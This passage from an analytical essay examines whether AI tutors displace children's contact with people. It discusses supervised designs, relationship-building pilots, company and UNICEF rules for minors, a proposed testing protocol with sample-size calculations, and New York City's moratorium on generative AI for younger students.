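Some AI tutors are designed to include human contact. In the British trial of LearnLM, a human tutor approved or rewrote every message, and pupils did at least as well as with a human tutor alone. The human tutor can notice when a pupil is fed up, but only if she isn't supervising too many pupils. Suppose that each pupil needs a reply every minute and she takes ten seconds to check one. She could supervise six pupils, but she would have no time to greet them or ask how they are. Supervision may also disappear when schools adopt these tools more widely. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that England's human tutors want the government to consult them before it introduces AI tutoring because they fear that the tools will lack human oversight.

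A cheaper design involves an adult only when something seems wrong. Hills and Henkel explain that the developers of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. This protects a child in trouble if an adult reads the message, but it doesn't encourage an ordinary child like Maya to talk to people more.

A few developers have tried to make tools that lead students back to people. The Christensen Institute, an American think tank, worked with ten companies that give students guidance on college and careers. Each company added or studied a feature meant to help students build and use relationships, and the institute's *Prosocial Possibilities* gives one main result for each.

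| Platform | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roadtrip Nation | Practice career conversations with an AI | Confidence in booking a real one rose 6.7 percentage points |
| ESAI | Asking students who is "in their corner" | 10% named their counsellor |
| Viacela | Matching students' interests with mentors | 33% used the feature that identifies interests |
| Uprooted Academy | Prompts to contact supporters, who list how they can help | All the supporters responded within 48 hours |
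| Overgrad | A directory of former students | 75% preferred an introduction from a counsellor to writing to strangers |
| Climb Together | An AI voice coach for career conversations | 48% of those who practised with peers grew more confident in using connections to find work |
| InScribe | Following other students' posts | 85.4% felt they belonged at their college, but only 62.5% felt connected to peers |
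| FutureFit AI | An AI networking coach | 90% got as far as the message to a contact |
| REACH Pathways | Videos and a map of one's own contacts | 92% felt more confident about asking a contact for help |
| iCouldBe | Analysis of students' existing maps of contacts | 48% said their contacts helped with school or careers |

These results are weak evidence that the features work. The groups were small and weren't compared with similar students who lacked the feature. Several figures describe students' preferences or existing contacts, not the features' effects. The closest to an effect on behaviour is the 90 percent who got as far as a message, and some of them may never have sent it. One student struck up a conversation with a retired professor after using Climb Together's coach, and the professor became her mentor, but this is only one case.

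A tool that prepares people for human contact can also become another reason to avoid it. In the FutureFit results, one user found the AI coach "nearly stress-free compared to having a talk with an in-person mentor".

The pilots are more useful as a source of ideas. Uprooted Academy found that many students had people to turn to but didn't know what to ask them for, and that specific prompts were easier to act on. An AI tutor for younger children could use this by asking Maya at the start of the year whom she likes to ask about maths. She might name her father and Leila. When she gets stuck on a word problem, the tutor could suggest that she ask one of them to draw it with her. Because she chose the names, the tutor wouldn't send her to a parent she fears. It would have to remember the names, which the English standards probably allow because the names bear directly on her learning.

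### Rules from AI companies and UNICEF

Most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general chatbots, so developers' own rules for minors may affect more of them than England's standards do. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and in December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, its models should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. They should also treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what users can expect.

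The principle about offline relationships has the same aim as England's reminders to ask a classmate or teacher. But OpenAI lets its models say "I" and chat about almost anything, and its principles don't require a report to a teacher. They also depend on OpenAI knowing which users are under 18. Maya is eleven, and OpenAI doesn't officially allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so the principles weren't written for her even if she uses it every night. Anthropic keeps its own Claude app for adults. Since 2024 it has let other organisations build products for minors with its models if they add safeguards such as age checks and monitoring, which leaves much of the responsibility with the company that makes the tutor.

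UNICEF's guidance on AI and children is broader than England's standards but less specific, so it is harder for an engineer to follow. It asks governments and companies to meet ten requirements, which include safety, privacy, fairness and transparency as well as children's development and well-being. It also covers toys and home chatbots, which the English standards don't. The requirements are a good list of concerns, but a developer couldn't use them to decide how far the number of questions a child asks people may fall, or how to count those questions.

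### Safeguards that nobody has tested

There is little evidence that any of the rules a developer might follow protect children. In an October 2026 review, Saha and colleagues examined 100 studies of young people and AI from 2019 to 2026. For each risk, they recorded whether researchers had only proposed a safeguard, had built one, or had also evaluated it. For most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built a few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured whether the technology worked rather than whether it protected anyone. For example, a filter may correctly label 95 percent of test messages but leave children no safer if they take their questions elsewhere.

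The review covers research on computing and security, so it may miss evaluations by psychologists and education researchers. But the large trials of AI tutors didn't test these safeguards either.

The review also contains some of the few direct observations of displacement among children. Some children went quiet when classmates used AI answers to dismiss them, and questions shifted from classmates to the AI. Quieter students asked teachers even fewer questions than before. This counts against the hope that practising with an AI tutor will help a shy boy speak up in class, though the review doesn't show how common the pattern is.

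England plans to check products more formally. In November 2026 the government proposed a certification scheme that it would run itself, and it might make the scheme compulsory if too few companies join, according to Lucas (2026) in *Ed tech certification scheme*. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the plans cover AI tutors and would require companies to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

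A certificate will be worth little if it depends on what companies write about their own products. In its *Written evidence* to the British parliament, the EDDS Institute argues that current checks rely on such descriptions and don't test whether systems are safe in real conditions. It wants independent auditors to examine how products behave. The institute carries out such audits, so it could benefit from the change, but the criticism is fair, because a company can truthfully state that its tutor reminds children to ask a teacher even if no child ever does.

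### A test in two stages

Developers could run the first stage of testing before any child uses the tutor, with language models playing the pupils. The software firm Comprendo used this method to measure how often models gave answers away. To test how the tutor handles relationships, the simulated pupils would need different scripts. One could ask for the answers at nine in the evening, another could complain about a friend and try to get the tutor to agree, and a third could say that she is afraid to go home. Scripts should also run over many sessions, because a tutor with memory might behave well at first but act like a best friend by the end of term.

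People who don't work for the developer should write the scoring rules. The British government similarly plans to have teachers help create example classroom interactions and scoring criteria for AI tools in schools, according to Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*. The rules should penalise a tutor for discouraging a child from asking people or for sending her to her teacher with pointless questions.

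Running many simulated conversations can reveal rare failures. If a tutor fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* = 3/*p*. So 300 conversations without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But a tutor that has 100,000 conversations a week could still fail in up to 1,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without a failure, which is impractical with children but manageable with simulated pupils.

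Simulated pupils can't show what happens to real friendships. They also tend to be more articulate and patient than a tired eleven-year-old, so a tutor could pass these tests and still work badly in a real school. The second stage is therefore a classroom trial.

Researchers could randomly assign whole classes to a school year of ordinary teaching, the AI tutor, or the same tutor with features that encourage children to ask people. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the tutor displaces human contact, and comparing the last two would show whether the features help.

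The main outcome should be the number of questions children ask people. For a week before the trial and a week each term, observers could count questions in lessons, and children could record each evening whom they had asked for help. The researchers should also measure relationships, by using the Student–Teacher Relationship Scale and by asking classmates whom they would go to for help. A maths test taken without AI would measure learning. The developer should not be able to train the tutor on any of these measures.

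Such a trial could be much smaller than one designed to detect changes in kindness. Suppose that children ask people 20 questions a week on average, with an SD of 10, and that the school will accept a loss of at most two. Two questions are 0.2 SD, so the earlier formula gives

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392 children in each group.

If counts within a class of 25 correlate at 0.05, this rises to about 860 children, or 35 classes, per group. Three groups would need 105 classes and about 2,600 children. Classmates share a teacher who may welcome or discourage questions, so their counts could easily correlate at 0.2. The trial would then need about 91 classes per group, although also counting questions before the trial would reduce that number.

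Before approving a tutor, a school should want evidence that the loss is smaller than two questions. A finding of no significant loss isn't enough, because a very small trial will almost never find one. If the estimated loss is 0.5 questions, with a confidence interval from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 2.5, the tutor hasn't passed, because the loss could still be larger than two. Researchers should also report results separately for children who asked few questions at the start.

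By the end of the year, the developer will probably have changed the model. Under the English standards, companies should already test new versions for safety before release, so the developer could repeat the simulated conversations with each one. The developer would need to run a new classroom trial only after a bigger change, such as adding a voice or memory.

### New York City's moratorium

Schools could also keep AI away from younger children until there is better evidence. In September 2026, New York City's public schools began a school-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade (roughly up to age 14). High-school students can still use it and will have classes on AI twice a year, according to ABC News.

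Supporters of a pause point out that nobody knows the long-term effects of AI tutors. Tollon and Wieczorek argue in *Written evidence*, submitted to the British parliament, that schools usually pilot and evaluate changes to teaching more rigorously than they have AI tutors. They also think harm to a child's capacity for relationships may be hard to undo. By contrast, many American children would lose little by waiting a year. The maths gains with Khanmigo in Tennessee were small, and the exercises alone might have produced them.

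Some campaigners go further and claim, in *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools*, that researchers have already shown that generative AI can harm the way children think, feel and get on with others. The evidence on social development doesn't support so strong a claim, because most of it comes from surveys or from adults. In Britain, Waugh told parliament in November that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026), but his government is also planning AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils.

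The main argument against a moratorium is that it covers the wrong products. A school can remove a tutor that reports to teachers and withholds answers, but it can't remove ChatGPT from a child's phone, so Maya would lose the more careful tool and still have ChatGPT. Teachers might also hear less about how pupils use AI, because pupils who expect disapproval tend to hide it. Some children would lose help that nobody else gives them. The gains in Sierra Leone were much larger than those in Tennessee, and a New York pupil whose school can't find a maths teacher may have more to gain than most American pupils.

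A moratorium doesn't provide extra human attention either. If a school removes its AI tutor without replacing it, a child stuck on fractions will still be stuck unless she now asks someone for help.

The case for a pause is strongest for the youngest children. They learn more from live contact than older children do, find it harder to spot a machine's subtle mistakes, and seldom have homework they need help with. The case is weaker for thirteen-year-olds, many of whom already use chatbots at home. A pause that exempted properly run trials would protect most pupils while researchers tested tutors with the rest. Without such trials, New York will have to decide what to do in 2027 with little more evidence of its own than it had in 2026.
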